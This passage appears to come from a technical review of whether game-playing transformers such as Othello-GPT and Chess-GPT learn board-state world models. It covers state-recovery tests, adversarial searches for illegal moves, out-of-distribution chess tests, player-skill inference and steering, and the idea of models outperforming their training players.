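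In circuit theory, a collection of circuits usually counts as an algorithm only if one short program can generate them all. By a loose analogy, the network's rules are less of a jumble if a short description can generate them. The legal-move patterns pass this test easily, since a square, a direction and a number specify each one, and Maar's flip rules appear to pass too. However, the network may still have learned each rule separately, so it could be missing some. One way to check would be to compare common patterns with rare ones, such as a line of six trapped discs. A general method should handle both, while separately learned rules should work less well for the rare ones.

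Philosophers have used Othello-GPT to ask what counts as understanding. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to what it models, and supports good predictions. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and Othello-GPT has some understanding of both the game and the board.

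Freeborn also argues that what neural networks learn is usually "fractured", a patchwork of rules that each work locally. Training tends to find such patchworks first, and once they predict well enough, it does little to replace them with anything simpler. He contrasts this with a network that learns to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general method, helped by a penalty on large weights.

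Beckmann and Queloz distinguish tracking the state of the world from finding a compact principle that unifies many facts, and they argue that either can coexist with cruder heuristics in the same network. Othello-GPT clearly tracks the state of the board. The evidence that it has found a compact principle is much weaker and comes mainly from Maar.

A large set of local rules can still be a world model if it covers enough cases. Li and colleagues' success in editing the network's board to unreachable positions is strong evidence that its rules for legal moves cover enough. But those edits changed the board after the network had largely computed it, so they bypassed rules like the one for a4. The evidence that the network also tracks flips correctly comes mostly from probes on ordinary random games, where rules that are usually right would do well.

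## Whether the learned rules hold beyond familiar games

Rules that are only usually right should fail in unusual games. Researchers have tested networks for such failures by comparing the moves a network allows after different move lists, steering games away from typical play, and building opponents that search for mistakes.

### Same board, same future

In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues set a strict standard for learning a game. They treat the game as a set of states, with rules that fix which moves each state allows and which state comes next. A model recovers the rules if, after every legal move list s that leads to a state q,

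continuations the model accepts after s = continuations the rules allow from q

A continuation is a sequence of further moves of any length. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above a cut-off, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1%. They need a cut-off because a network gives at least a tiny probability to everything in its vocabulary. A model can fail by accepting an illegal move or by rejecting a legal one.

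Nobody can check every continuation of every game, and checking only the next move can be misleading, as the Connect Four example showed. To avoid these problems, Vafa and colleagues use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s. It implies that two move lists lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are legal after both. Researchers can therefore test whether a model tracks the state by looking only at its outputs, without a probe.

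The compression test checks whether a model treats two move lists the same way when they lead to the same state. In Othello, "f5 f6 e6 f4 e3" and "f5 f4 e3 f6 e6" give the same board, on which White can play c5, d2, d3, d6, d7 or f2. A model that has recovered the rules accepts exactly these six moves after either list, and the same continuations from there. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the model after one list, each running to the end of the game, and check whether the model also accepts them after the other list. The pair fails if the model rejects any move.

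The distinction test uses two boards, such as those after "f5 f6" and "f5 f4". Black can play d3 on either board. White can then answer with c4 only after "f5 f4", because the move traps the discs on d4 and e4 against White's disc on f4. After "f5 f6", f4 is empty, so c4 traps nothing. The sequence "d3 c4" separates the two boards because it is legal on only one of them. Recall is the share of such sequences that the model also treats as separating. Precision is the share of sequences the model treats as separating that actually do separate the boards.

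Vafa and colleagues ran both tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, with 1,000 samples for each test.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship version | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic version | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic version, trained on random games, comes close to full recovery on these tests, but the championship version, trained on human games, does no better than an untrained network at recognising that two move sequences lead to the same board.

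The compression test starts mostly from early positions. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that appeared in at least two. Those games form about 500,000 pairs, but Othello games diverge so quickly that hardly any pair would still share a board after ten moves. The continuations still reach the endgame, which makes the synthetic version's 0.98 more impressive.

The test is also very strict, because thirty continuations of about 50 moves each add up to 1,500 moves. If the model treated each move consistently 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 22% of pairs, and at 99% it would pass almost none. A model could therefore score 0.00 even if it usually treats the two routes alike.

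Chawla and colleagues have a measure for random games that doesn't need a cut-off:

α = 1 − (network's excess loss) / (excess loss of guessing evenly among all moves)

Excess loss is the loss beyond that of a perfect predictor, so a perfect network scores 1. Their network trained on ordinary Othello scored 0.995. In a position with four legal moves, that would mean an excess loss of about 0.014, far below the 0.22 that would result from treating one illegal square as legal. Because the score is an average, it could hide a failure to learn a rule that rarely matters, but it suggests that the synthetic version's good results don't depend on the choice of 1%.

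### Telling bad moves from illegal ones

The cut-off causes more trouble with human games. Good Othello players rarely play b2 early because it tends to give the opponent the a1 corner. A network that predicts such players accurately might give b2 a probability of 0.5% when the move is legal. The test would count this as rejecting a legal move, even if the network had tracked the board perfectly.

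Random games don't have this problem. An Othello position always has far fewer than 100 legal moves, so when all are equally likely, each has a probability well above the 1% cut-off.

Even a perfect predictor of human games could fail the compression test. The order of moves gives hints about who is playing, so the best probability estimate for a mediocre move might be 1.2% after one move sequence and 0.8% after another that leads to the same board. The test would count this difference as a failure to recognise the board.

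Lowering the cut-off makes the model accept illegal moves too. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to one in a million for a network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan, compression rose from 0.46 to 0.99, but recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11. They don't give a similar comparison for Othello, so the championship version's low scores are weak evidence that it doesn't know the rules.

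Their replacement test is much better evidence. The network proposes each move in a game, and with some probability the researchers replace its proposal with another legal move. The table shows how many games ended without an illegal proposal.

| Share of moves replaced | Synthetic, random replacement | Championship, random replacement | Synthetic, least likely replacement | Championship, least likely replacement |
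|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 66% | 98% | 70% |
| 10% | 97% | 5% | 99% | 1% |
| 25% | 97% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% | 97% | 0% |

In the last two columns, the replacement is the legal move that the network itself considers least likely.

This test has no probability cut-off, so a network can give every bad move a tiny probability and still pass, as long as the move it proposes is legal. The championship version's collapse therefore can't be a side effect of predicting that people avoid bad moves.

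In the 1% row, a 60-move game has about a 55% chance of containing no random replacement. If all the games without a replacement stayed valid, only about a quarter of the games with one or more did. Most of the games in that second group would have had just one replacement, so a single random move was usually enough to lead to an illegal proposal later.

The perfect scores in the top row are weaker evidence than they seem. In the taxi version of the test, the network always takes its most probable option. If the Othello version works the same way, all of a network's games without replacements are identical, and each perfect score comes from a single repeated game. On human games held back from training, the championship network's most probable move was illegal about three times per game.

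The replacement test doesn't show whether the championship version fails to track the board or tracks it but misapplies the rules. It also doesn't show that human games are bad training data, because this network was trained on so few of them. Later experiments with chess help address the question of training data.

### Opponents that look for illegal replies

Random replacements find a network's weak spots only by luck. Balogh and Jelasity search for them deliberately. Their standard is soundness. A model is sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal move list that leaves at least one legal move:

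m(s) ∈ W(s) for every such list s

Here m(s) is the model's choice and W(s) is the set of legal moves. This condition is weaker than recovery, since a sound model may ignore most legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose it partly because a theorem E. Mark Gold published in 1967 implies that no method can always learn a set of rules exactly from valid examples alone. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that learning to produce only valid sequences is possible in theory under reasonable assumptions.

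One illegal move by a network is enough to disprove soundness. To find one, Balogh and Jelasity had programs play White, using only legal moves, against their chess networks, which played Black and always chose their most probable output. Each network played from 1,000 openings, each consisting of ten moves from its own training records.

The strongest programs look one move ahead. For each legal move a, they compute the probabilities the network would give to illegal replies b. One version then plays the move that maximizes

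max over illegal b of M(b | s, a)

where M is the network's probability. Another version maximizes the total probability of the illegal replies it considers. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity also used an opponent that played at random and one that played whichever legal move the network itself rated most likely for White.

The table shows how often each opponent caused errors in networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction. The last column is for the version that maximizes total probability.

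| Training games | Random opponent | Opponent playing the network's favourite moves | Opponent seeking illegal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 41.9% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 17.2% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 51.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million with the chess engine Stockfish as White | 14.9% | 19.0% | 64.4% |
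| 16 million human, from Lichess | 10.7% | 28.7% | 48.1% |

None of these networks is sound, although those trained on the largest collections make legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games. Training on more games generally helped, whatever kind they were.

Besides illegal moves, the errors in the table include cases where a network predicts the token that marks the end of the record but the game isn't over under the rules. Balogh and Jelasity's decision to count these as errors is questionable for human games, since about 70% of the Lichess games end early, mostly because someone resigns, agrees to a draw or runs out of time. A network that predicts the end of the record in a hopeless position may be predicting that the player will resign.

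This matters most for the Lichess network's 28.7% in the middle column. Illegal moves account for only 3.0 percentage points of that figure, and early endings account for 21.2. Against opponents that sought illegal replies, illegal moves usually made up most of the errors.

The Lichess network looks the most reliable in the table partly because the openings are familiar. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the games from random legal openings that weren't in the training data. The opponent in the last column below is the version that searches for the single most probable illegal reply.

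| Opening | Random opponent | Opponent seeking an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 11% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that networks trained on human games keep returning to familiar positions, because they predict sensible moves as well as legal ones. An opponent has to counteract this tendency, whereas a long random opening has already moved the game away from such positions. The steady rise from row to row fits their explanation.

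The errors are seldom crude. The most common ones included choosing a piece that couldn't legally move, for instance because it was blocked or had to stay put to protect the king, and making moves such as jumping over another piece. Balogh and Jelasity point out that only two of their seven kinds of error, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly show that a network represents the board incorrectly. The others could also come from misapplying the rules.

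A network that is given the board is a useful contrast because it has nothing to track. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions to predict Stockfish's preferred move from a written description of the board. They removed from the training data all positions with extra pieces, such as a third white queen, or with two bishops of one side on the same colour of square. They then tested the network on positions of those kinds and on others even further from the training data.

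| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions from the variant Chess960 | 96.5% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% |

The rules this network learned hold well beyond its training data, but not perfectly. In the unusual puzzles it made four illegal moves, each time moving a piece that had to stay put to protect the king. Errors in tracking earlier moves can't explain these mistakes. Some of the errors in Balogh and Jelasity's networks may also come from misapplied rules, though the comparison is loose, because Mészáros and colleagues used a much larger network and no opponent that searched for errors.

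### Random games as training data

In Othello, the network trained on random games did far better than the one trained on human games. In chess, nearly every attack succeeded against the network trained on 10 million random games, while about half succeeded against the Lichess network. The two studies' results seem to conflict on which kind of game is better for learning the rules.

The synthetic version's much larger training set explains part of the Othello result. With equal amounts of data, the kind of game made much less difference. Both of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks trained on 500,000 games, one on random games and the other on high-quality play, failed almost every time against the strongest opponents.

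The studies also use different criteria. To recover the rules, a network has to accept every legal move, including very bad ones, so training on random games helps. To be sound, it only has to rank one legal move above all the illegal ones, and training on random games makes this harder. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, and a network trained on random games spreads its probability thinly over them, so an illegal move can rank first with only a few percent. A network trained on human games might give an obvious recapture 60%, and an illegal move would have to exceed that to rank first.

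Balogh and Jelasity's own data support this explanation. They also compared the legal moves with the moves to which each network gave at least 1% probability. By this measure, the networks trained on random games did better than those trained on human or engine games. The networks' ranking therefore depends on whether the test covers all legal moves or only the top choice.

Stronger play also shortens games. Against the random opponent, the Lichess network's games lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games. The Lichess network presumably checkmated its opponent early, which left fewer chances for an error. But it also made fewer errors per 100 replies, about 0.4 compared with about 1.3 for the other network, so shorter games don't fully explain why it made fewer errors.

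Early endings also inflate the gap. The opponent seeking the single most probable illegal reply succeeded 97% of the time against the network trained on 10 million random games, but in about half of those successes the network had wrongly predicted that the game was over. After 60 random opening moves, the same opponent succeeded 86% of the time against the Lichess network. Much of that network's apparent advantage therefore disappears when it plays from positions that people wouldn't reach.

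The synthetic version of Othello-GPT hasn't passed a test as hard as this one. Vafa and colleagues' replacement test used an opponent that played the move to which the network gave the lowest probability, and in the chess experiments that kind of opponent was about as weak as a random one. The synthetic version isn't strictly sound either, because it very occasionally chose an illegal move even in ordinary random games. It is not known how often an opponent designed to cause such errors would succeed.

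### Games longer than any in training

Many of the chess networks broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, counting both players' moves. Balogh and Jelasity had removed all longer games from the training data. They conclude that the networks don't use an abstract board state independent of game length.

A simpler explanation is that the networks never learn useful position vectors for moves past the 150th. They follow the design of GPT-2, which encodes the order of tokens by learning a separate vector for each position in the sequence and adding it to the token's own vector. No training game is longer than 150 moves, so the vectors for later positions are essentially noise. A network could therefore represent the board perfectly and still fail once a game passes that limit.

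Balogh and Jelasity's other experiments partly test this explanation. They trained 24 more networks with the design of LLaMA, which uses rotary position codes instead of a separate vector for each position. These codes make attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. The networks could still play legal moves after move 150, especially those trained to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the position codes are the reason.

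The result favours the simpler explanation but doesn't fully confirm it. The LLaMA networks still clearly tended to fail around move 150. They would also have had no training on very long distances between tokens, and they may have learned that records never run longer than this. A cleaner test would train the GPT-2 design on the same games but start each one at a random position number, so that all the position vectors get some training. If the networks still failed after 150 moves, untrained position vectors couldn't be the reason.

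This explanation affects how to interpret some very high error rates. When Balogh and Jelasity taught a network to spread its probability evenly over the legal options in the Lichess games, even the random opponent caused an error 91% of the time. Yet their breakdown attributes only 15 percentage points to illegal moves and 2 to early endings, and the games lasted 132 moves on average after the ten-move opening. Most of the unexplained errors probably came just after the limit. If so, the 91% mainly reflects the position codes and is weak evidence about whether the network knows the rules.

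The rise in the Lichess network's errors after random openings is harder to explain this way. An opening of 20 random moves is far below the limit, yet it raised the illegal-reply opponent's success rate from about 39% to 67%.

### Which boards the networks treat as alike

A network might play legal moves in unfamiliar games and still not rely on the board when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with what they call an inductive-bias probe. They give a trained network a small new task and look at how it generalizes, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

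For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move lists leading to the same board had the same label. They trained the network further on 100 labelled examples and recorded its answers for other move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels and computed two scores:

- **Respecting state:** how often the network gives the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board.
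- **Distinguishing state:** how often it gives different answers for two move lists that lead to different boards.

Both measures are rescaled so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A network that gave the same answer to every input would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second.

In random games, two move lists that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could seem to recognise boards just by tracking which moves had occurred. Vafa and colleagues therefore used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same ten moves and end on the same board, along with the shorter lists found within them.

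Vafa and colleagues pretrained a transformer on random Othello games. It played legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 for respecting state (giving consistent answers for the same board) and 0.62 for distinguishing state (giving different answers for different boards). The same design without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other network designs, pretraining made answers for the same board more consistent but also made answers for different boards more alike. The researchers conclude that the networks don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

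They suggest that the networks instead group boards by their legal next moves. To check, they split pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The pretrained transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. All five designs scored lower when the moves were the same. They also fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the full board, and found that even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

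The grouping fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that probes read the squares that affect the next legal moves more accurately than the others.

The scores are weaker evidence that the networks lack a board. With random labels, there is no right answer for a board that the network hasn't seen labelled. A sensible learner might well give the same answer for two boards that differ by only one disc, which would lower its score for distinguishing state even if it represented both boards perfectly. Boards with the same legal moves are also likely to be similar in other ways. For example, they almost always have the same player to move. Comparing pairs matched by player to move and number of differing discs would show whether legal moves matter apart from these similarities.

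Other results from Vafa and colleagues show that pretraining does teach the transformer something useful about the whole board. They trained the pretrained transformer on three new questions, such as whether there are more black or white discs, and compared it with a model of the same design trained from scratch.

| Question about the board | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
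| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Counting discs requires information about squares all over the board, including many that don't affect the next move, so it would be hard for a network that kept only the list of legal moves. The pretrained transformer probably retains much of the board, as ordinary probes also indicate, but when trained on only 100 arbitrary labels, it doesn't reliably generalize according to the board state.

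## What the network infers about the players

To predict human games well, a network needs to estimate the players' skill as well as track the board. A beginner may take a pawn that a master would leave alone, so the best prediction for a given position depends on who is playing.

Tests of the Maia models show how large the difference is. These networks predict human chess moves, but unlike Chess-GPT, they receive the board directly instead of tracking it from a move record. Each original Maia model learned from players at one rating level. Maia-2, a later version, is a single network that also receives both players' ratings. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) measured how often each network's top prediction matched the player's move.

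| Players tested | Maia for 1100-rated players | Maia for 1900-rated players | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (the weakest group) | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| Advanced | 49.1% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Master | 45.9% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

The 1100 model beat the 1900 model by three points on the weakest group and lost to it by seven on the masters. Chess-GPT has to predict both kinds of player without seeing any ratings, so it can only estimate their skill from their moves. Some other networks that read move lists are given ratings. *Allie*, the network in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), receives both players' ratings at the start of each list.

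### Averaging over kinds of player

Suppose there are k kinds of player. Write h for the moves so far, s for the board they lead to, and πⱼ for the policy of kind j. The best forecast is a weighted average:

q(a | h) = w₁(h) π₁(a | s) + … + wₖ(h) πₖ(a | s)

The weight wⱼ(h) is the probability that the player about to move is of kind j, given the moves so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to

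(share of players who are of kind j) × πⱼ(a₁ | s₁) × πⱼ(a₂ | s₂) × …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are this player's earlier moves and s₁, s₂ and so on are the positions in which the player chose them.

In a made-up example, half the players are novices and half are masters. The current position has two plausible moves, taking a pawn or defending. Novices take the pawn 60% of the time and masters 20%.

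| The player's earlier moves | Probability of a novice | Forecast for taking the pawn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| One that novices choose three times as often as masters | 75% | 50% |
| Two of that kind | 90% | 56% |
| Two of that kind, then one that masters choose nine times as often | 50% | 40% |

If the player is a novice, a forecast of 40% has an average loss of 0.754. The 56% forecast lowers this to 0.676, close to 0.673, the minimum for a forecaster who knows the player is a novice. Training therefore rewards a network for estimating who is playing.

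In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested whether transformers learn this kind of averaging by training a small one on sequences of coin tosses, for which the best forecast can be calculated. Each sequence came from a coin that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the training data didn't label which. After one head, the best forecast for another rises from 50% to 68%. The researchers trained a second network on coins with every possible bias. Over 256 predictions on the 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits.

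Nobody can calculate the best forecast for human chess this way. The coin experiment shows that a transformer can learn to weigh hidden sources correctly, but it doesn't show whether Chess-GPT does.

### How much moves say about a player

Human moves contain usable information about skill. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained seven simple models, one for each rating group. Each model predicts a move from the previous four alone, without the board position or the rules. They assigned each game to the rating group whose model gave its moves the highest total probability, which amounts to picking the kind of player with the largest weight in the formula above.

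After 16 moves, counting both sides, this method picked the right group 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. After 100 moves, its accuracy had fallen to 26.8% overall, and from 43.3% to 15.3% for the strongest group. Zhong and colleagues suggest that novices play erratically later in the game and that experts depart from common patterns. But extra moves shouldn't make the classification worse on average if the models describe the players accurately. Accuracy probably also fell because a model can learn little about a middlegame from four moves.

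Several games give much more information about a player than one game does. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a method that, given about 20 games by an unknown player, identified the player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time.

### Reading skill from Chess-GPT

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from Chess-GPT's activations between turns 25 and 35, since skill is hard to judge earlier. The probe was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. Most of the ratings were between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method could get fairly close by guessing near the middle.

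He then gave the probe an easier task with a clearer result, telling players below 1550 from players above 2050.

| Network | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

The trained networks clearly contain more accessible information about skill. The test leaves out everyone in the 500-point gap between the groups, so it doesn't show whether Chess-GPT can estimate a typical player's skill precisely. The probe may also be measuring the level of the whole game rather than White's skill in particular. Online opponents usually have similar ratings, so Black's moves help predict White's rating.

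The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, and the board probes at earlier ones. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate then affects which move it favours. But probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which he couldn't explain, so the skill probe's higher accuracy at the last layer is weak evidence for this account.

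### Adding and subtracting skill

To test whether Chess-GPT uses its estimate, Karvonen edited it. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average(strong) − average(weak)

He then added this skill vector to the residual stream at several layers, which should make the network predict stronger play, or subtracted it, which should make it predict weaker play. A vector made from the probe's weights also worked, though less well. He applied the edit at every character of the game, including the early turns he had not used to make the vector.

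The edited networks played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he puts at a rating of about 1300. A draw counted as half a win.

| Network and start of game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
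| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the normal starting position, adding skill helped only slightly. The true gain for the larger network may be less than 2.7 points. With 5,000 games per condition, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about a point, and Karvonen reports the best of the edit settings he tried. He points out that the average rating in the training games was 1,690, above the network's own playing strength. If the network was already predicting moves about as good as it could find, raising its estimate of the players' skill wouldn't help much.

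The large drop in play after subtracting the skill vector is less informative than it looks, because almost any disturbance can make a chess player worse. More than 98% of moves remained legal, so the edit hadn't simply broken the network. Adding a random vector of the same length would be a useful control, as it was in Davis and colleagues' board edits. An edit that improves play is harder to explain as general damage, so the improvement after random openings is the most interesting result.

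### Weak play after random moves

Starting games with twenty random moves cut the larger network's score from 69.6% to 16.7%. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen argues that the network played worse because it was predicting a weak player's moves. Strong players don't open with random moves, so a good predictor should continue the game with weak moves. He compares this to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that answered nonsense questions with more nonsense, which is a likely way for such a text to continue. The drop could also mean that the network had only learned to play in familiar positions.

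The evidence supports the idea that the network plays worse after random openings partly because it predicts the moves of weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill, and adding the skill vector recovered about half of the lost score. Adding the vector raised the smaller network's score by 15.6 points after random openings but only 5.2 from the normal start, where it also had plenty of games left to win. The vector therefore helped most where the network seemed to be predicting weak players.

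The probe result is the weaker of the two. The probe was trained on ordinary human games and could output only "weak" or "strong", so its output for a game unlike either group might not mean much.

Unequal starting positions are unlikely to explain the low scores. The random opening moves should give each side a winning position about equally often, which would pull scores towards 50%, not down to 17%. A more serious possibility is that the network tracks the board less accurately, or applies the rules less reliably, in strange positions. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess network, for example, made more errors after random openings. Such a weakness could account for the half of the score that the skill vector didn't restore. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* leaves open whether the missing half is due to poor generalization or to a crude edit.

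The skill vector might also improve moves in strange positions without correcting a mistaken estimate of the players. A better test would keep the position the same and change only the moves leading to it.

*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that plays chess well when given a move record to continue. Carlini took puzzles from Lichess games and used a program to find a different list of moves leading to each position, one that was legal but very implausible. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with these lists as with the moves from the real games. The positions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

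Carlini gives two possible explanations: the model inferred that the players were weak, or the odd moves confused its tracking of the board. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta et al., 2026) cites his work as showing that models adapt to the quality of the earlier moves, but his experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Repeating it on Chess-GPT could help separate them. If a probe read the board equally well after both lists and the network still chose worse moves after the implausible one, confusion about the board would be an unlikely cause.

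Another of Carlini's examples suggests that a model infers more than skill. He gave it a record headed with the names of Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and ratings of 2900 and 2800. White then brought out the king on the second move, a terrible opening known as the Bongcloud. The model replied by bringing out Black's king too. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and their opponents often join in, as happened in a real game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. If so, the "kinds of player" in the formula would have to include strong players who aren't being serious.

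### Copies of Chess-GPT trained on grandmasters

Frisoni and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of the 16-layer Chess-GPT, each on the games of a single grandmaster. The collections ranged from about 1,200 to 11,000 games, and they held back a fifth of each for testing. Only the chosen player's moves counted towards the training loss.

Each copy assigned higher probability to its own grandmaster's unseen games than to the other grandmasters' games on average. The difference was largest in the opening, where players have favourite systems, but it persisted into the endgame, so the copies had learned more than opening habits.

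The effect on individual predictions was small. For nine of the ten grandmasters, the copy trained on that player predicted the player's moves 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points better than the other copies did on average. The exception was Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who had by far the fewest training games. Each copy predicted between 45% and 50% of its own player's moves. Grandmasters seem to share most of what makes their moves predictable.

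The copies also didn't play as well as the grandmasters they imitated, whose ratings averaged 2,817. They scored between 57.8% and 65.6% against the weakest Stockfish level, up from 54.1% for the original network under the same rules. A network can predict nearly half of a grandmaster's moves and still lose games through mistakes on the rest. Between about 13% and 22% of the copies' games ended with an illegal move, which counted as an immediate loss.

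Frisoni and colleagues then joined five of the copies into one network, with a trained selector that chooses which two copies to use at each step of the computation. This resembles the weighted average over kinds of player, but it combines calculations inside the network's layers rather than finished forecasts. The two chosen copies received at least half of the selector's total weight 99.9% of the time, compared with about 20% when the copies had learned from shuffled mixtures of the grandmasters' games. The copies trained on individual players evidently differed in ways the selector could use. But the selector had no player labels, and its choices aren't estimates of who is playing.

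### One network at many skill levels

If Chess-GPT predicts weak moves because it infers that the players are weak, it should still encode the knowledge needed to predict stronger moves. Two 2026 studies examined this possibility in Maia models. Maia models receive the board and the players' ratings as inputs, so the studies show how a network can use a skill estimate but not how it could infer one from a move record. They therefore support this account of Chess-GPT only by analogy.

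In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating levels.

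That stability is partly built in. Maia-2 first processes the board without the ratings, so information about the concepts could already be there before skill has any effect. In a second, more convincing experiment, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's output layer, separately for each concept, to choose the best move. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions. It still reached 80.0% when the output layer learned only from activations produced at the highest rating.

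The activations at low ratings therefore contained enough information to find most of these moves. However, the retrained layers usually did worse than the original output layer on positions involving other concepts, so the experiment didn't show that these activations could support strong play overall.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked at where the later Maia-3 does its work. He removed the output of each attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads, giving more weight to those with larger effects:

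depth = sum of (layer × effect) / sum of effects

He applied this to forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, in this case the king and queen. As he raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's weights, the average depth increased by 0.52 layers, give or take a few hundredths, for pawn, bishop and rook forks, and by 0.88 for knight forks. The depth rose at each of the 18 steps. One early head had a roughly constant effect, while some later heads became much more important.

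The heads affecting blunders also moved deeper as the rating rose, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less probable. The shift therefore isn't just a sign of growing confidence in good moves. It was similar in puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves. Litman's measure covers only attention, so it doesn't show whether the MLPs follow the same pattern.

Together, the two studies suggest that imitating a weaker player changes how a network uses its chess knowledge more than how much of it is available. This fits Chess-GPT's partial recovery after random openings, where adding one vector restored moves the network could already find.

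### The board and the player

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) separates prediction into two tasks, learning how a process generates data and inferring from the data which state the process is in now. For chess records, the first task includes learning the rules and how different people play. In the second, the network must infer two hidden variables anew in every game, the board and the player.

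The 90.5% accuracy of Chess-GPT's skill probe is not directly comparable with the 99.6% accuracy of its board probe, partly because a game's moves determine the board position but provide only inconclusive evidence of a player's skill. Some strong players have bad games, and nobody has measured how accurately anyone could distinguish stronger from weaker players using the same moves.

While it is unclear what kind of player is moving, the best forecast needn't match any one player's habits. In the pawn example, novices take the pawn 60% of the time and masters 20%, but after two novice-like moves the best forecast is 56%. A network trained on many people's games can learn to make such blended forecasts and adjust them as a game goes on, without imitating any single player in its records.

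## Why a predictor of players can outplay them

A network that predicts weak players well also predicts their blunders, but Zhang and colleagues show that it can still play better than those players, depending on how its predictions are turned into moves. They call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms everyone who produced its training data.

### What counts as transcendence

Suppose k players produced the records. Write r(x, y) for the reward from playing move y in position x, such as the chance of going on to win. If a player chooses moves with probabilities π(y | x), the player's expected reward in that position is

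r(x, π) = sum over all moves y of π(y | x) × r(x, y)

Averaging this over a set of test positions gives the player's overall reward, R(π). A model M transcends its data if

R(M) > max(R(π₁), …, R(πₖ))

The model has to beat the best single contributor, but only on average, so it can still do worse in many positions.

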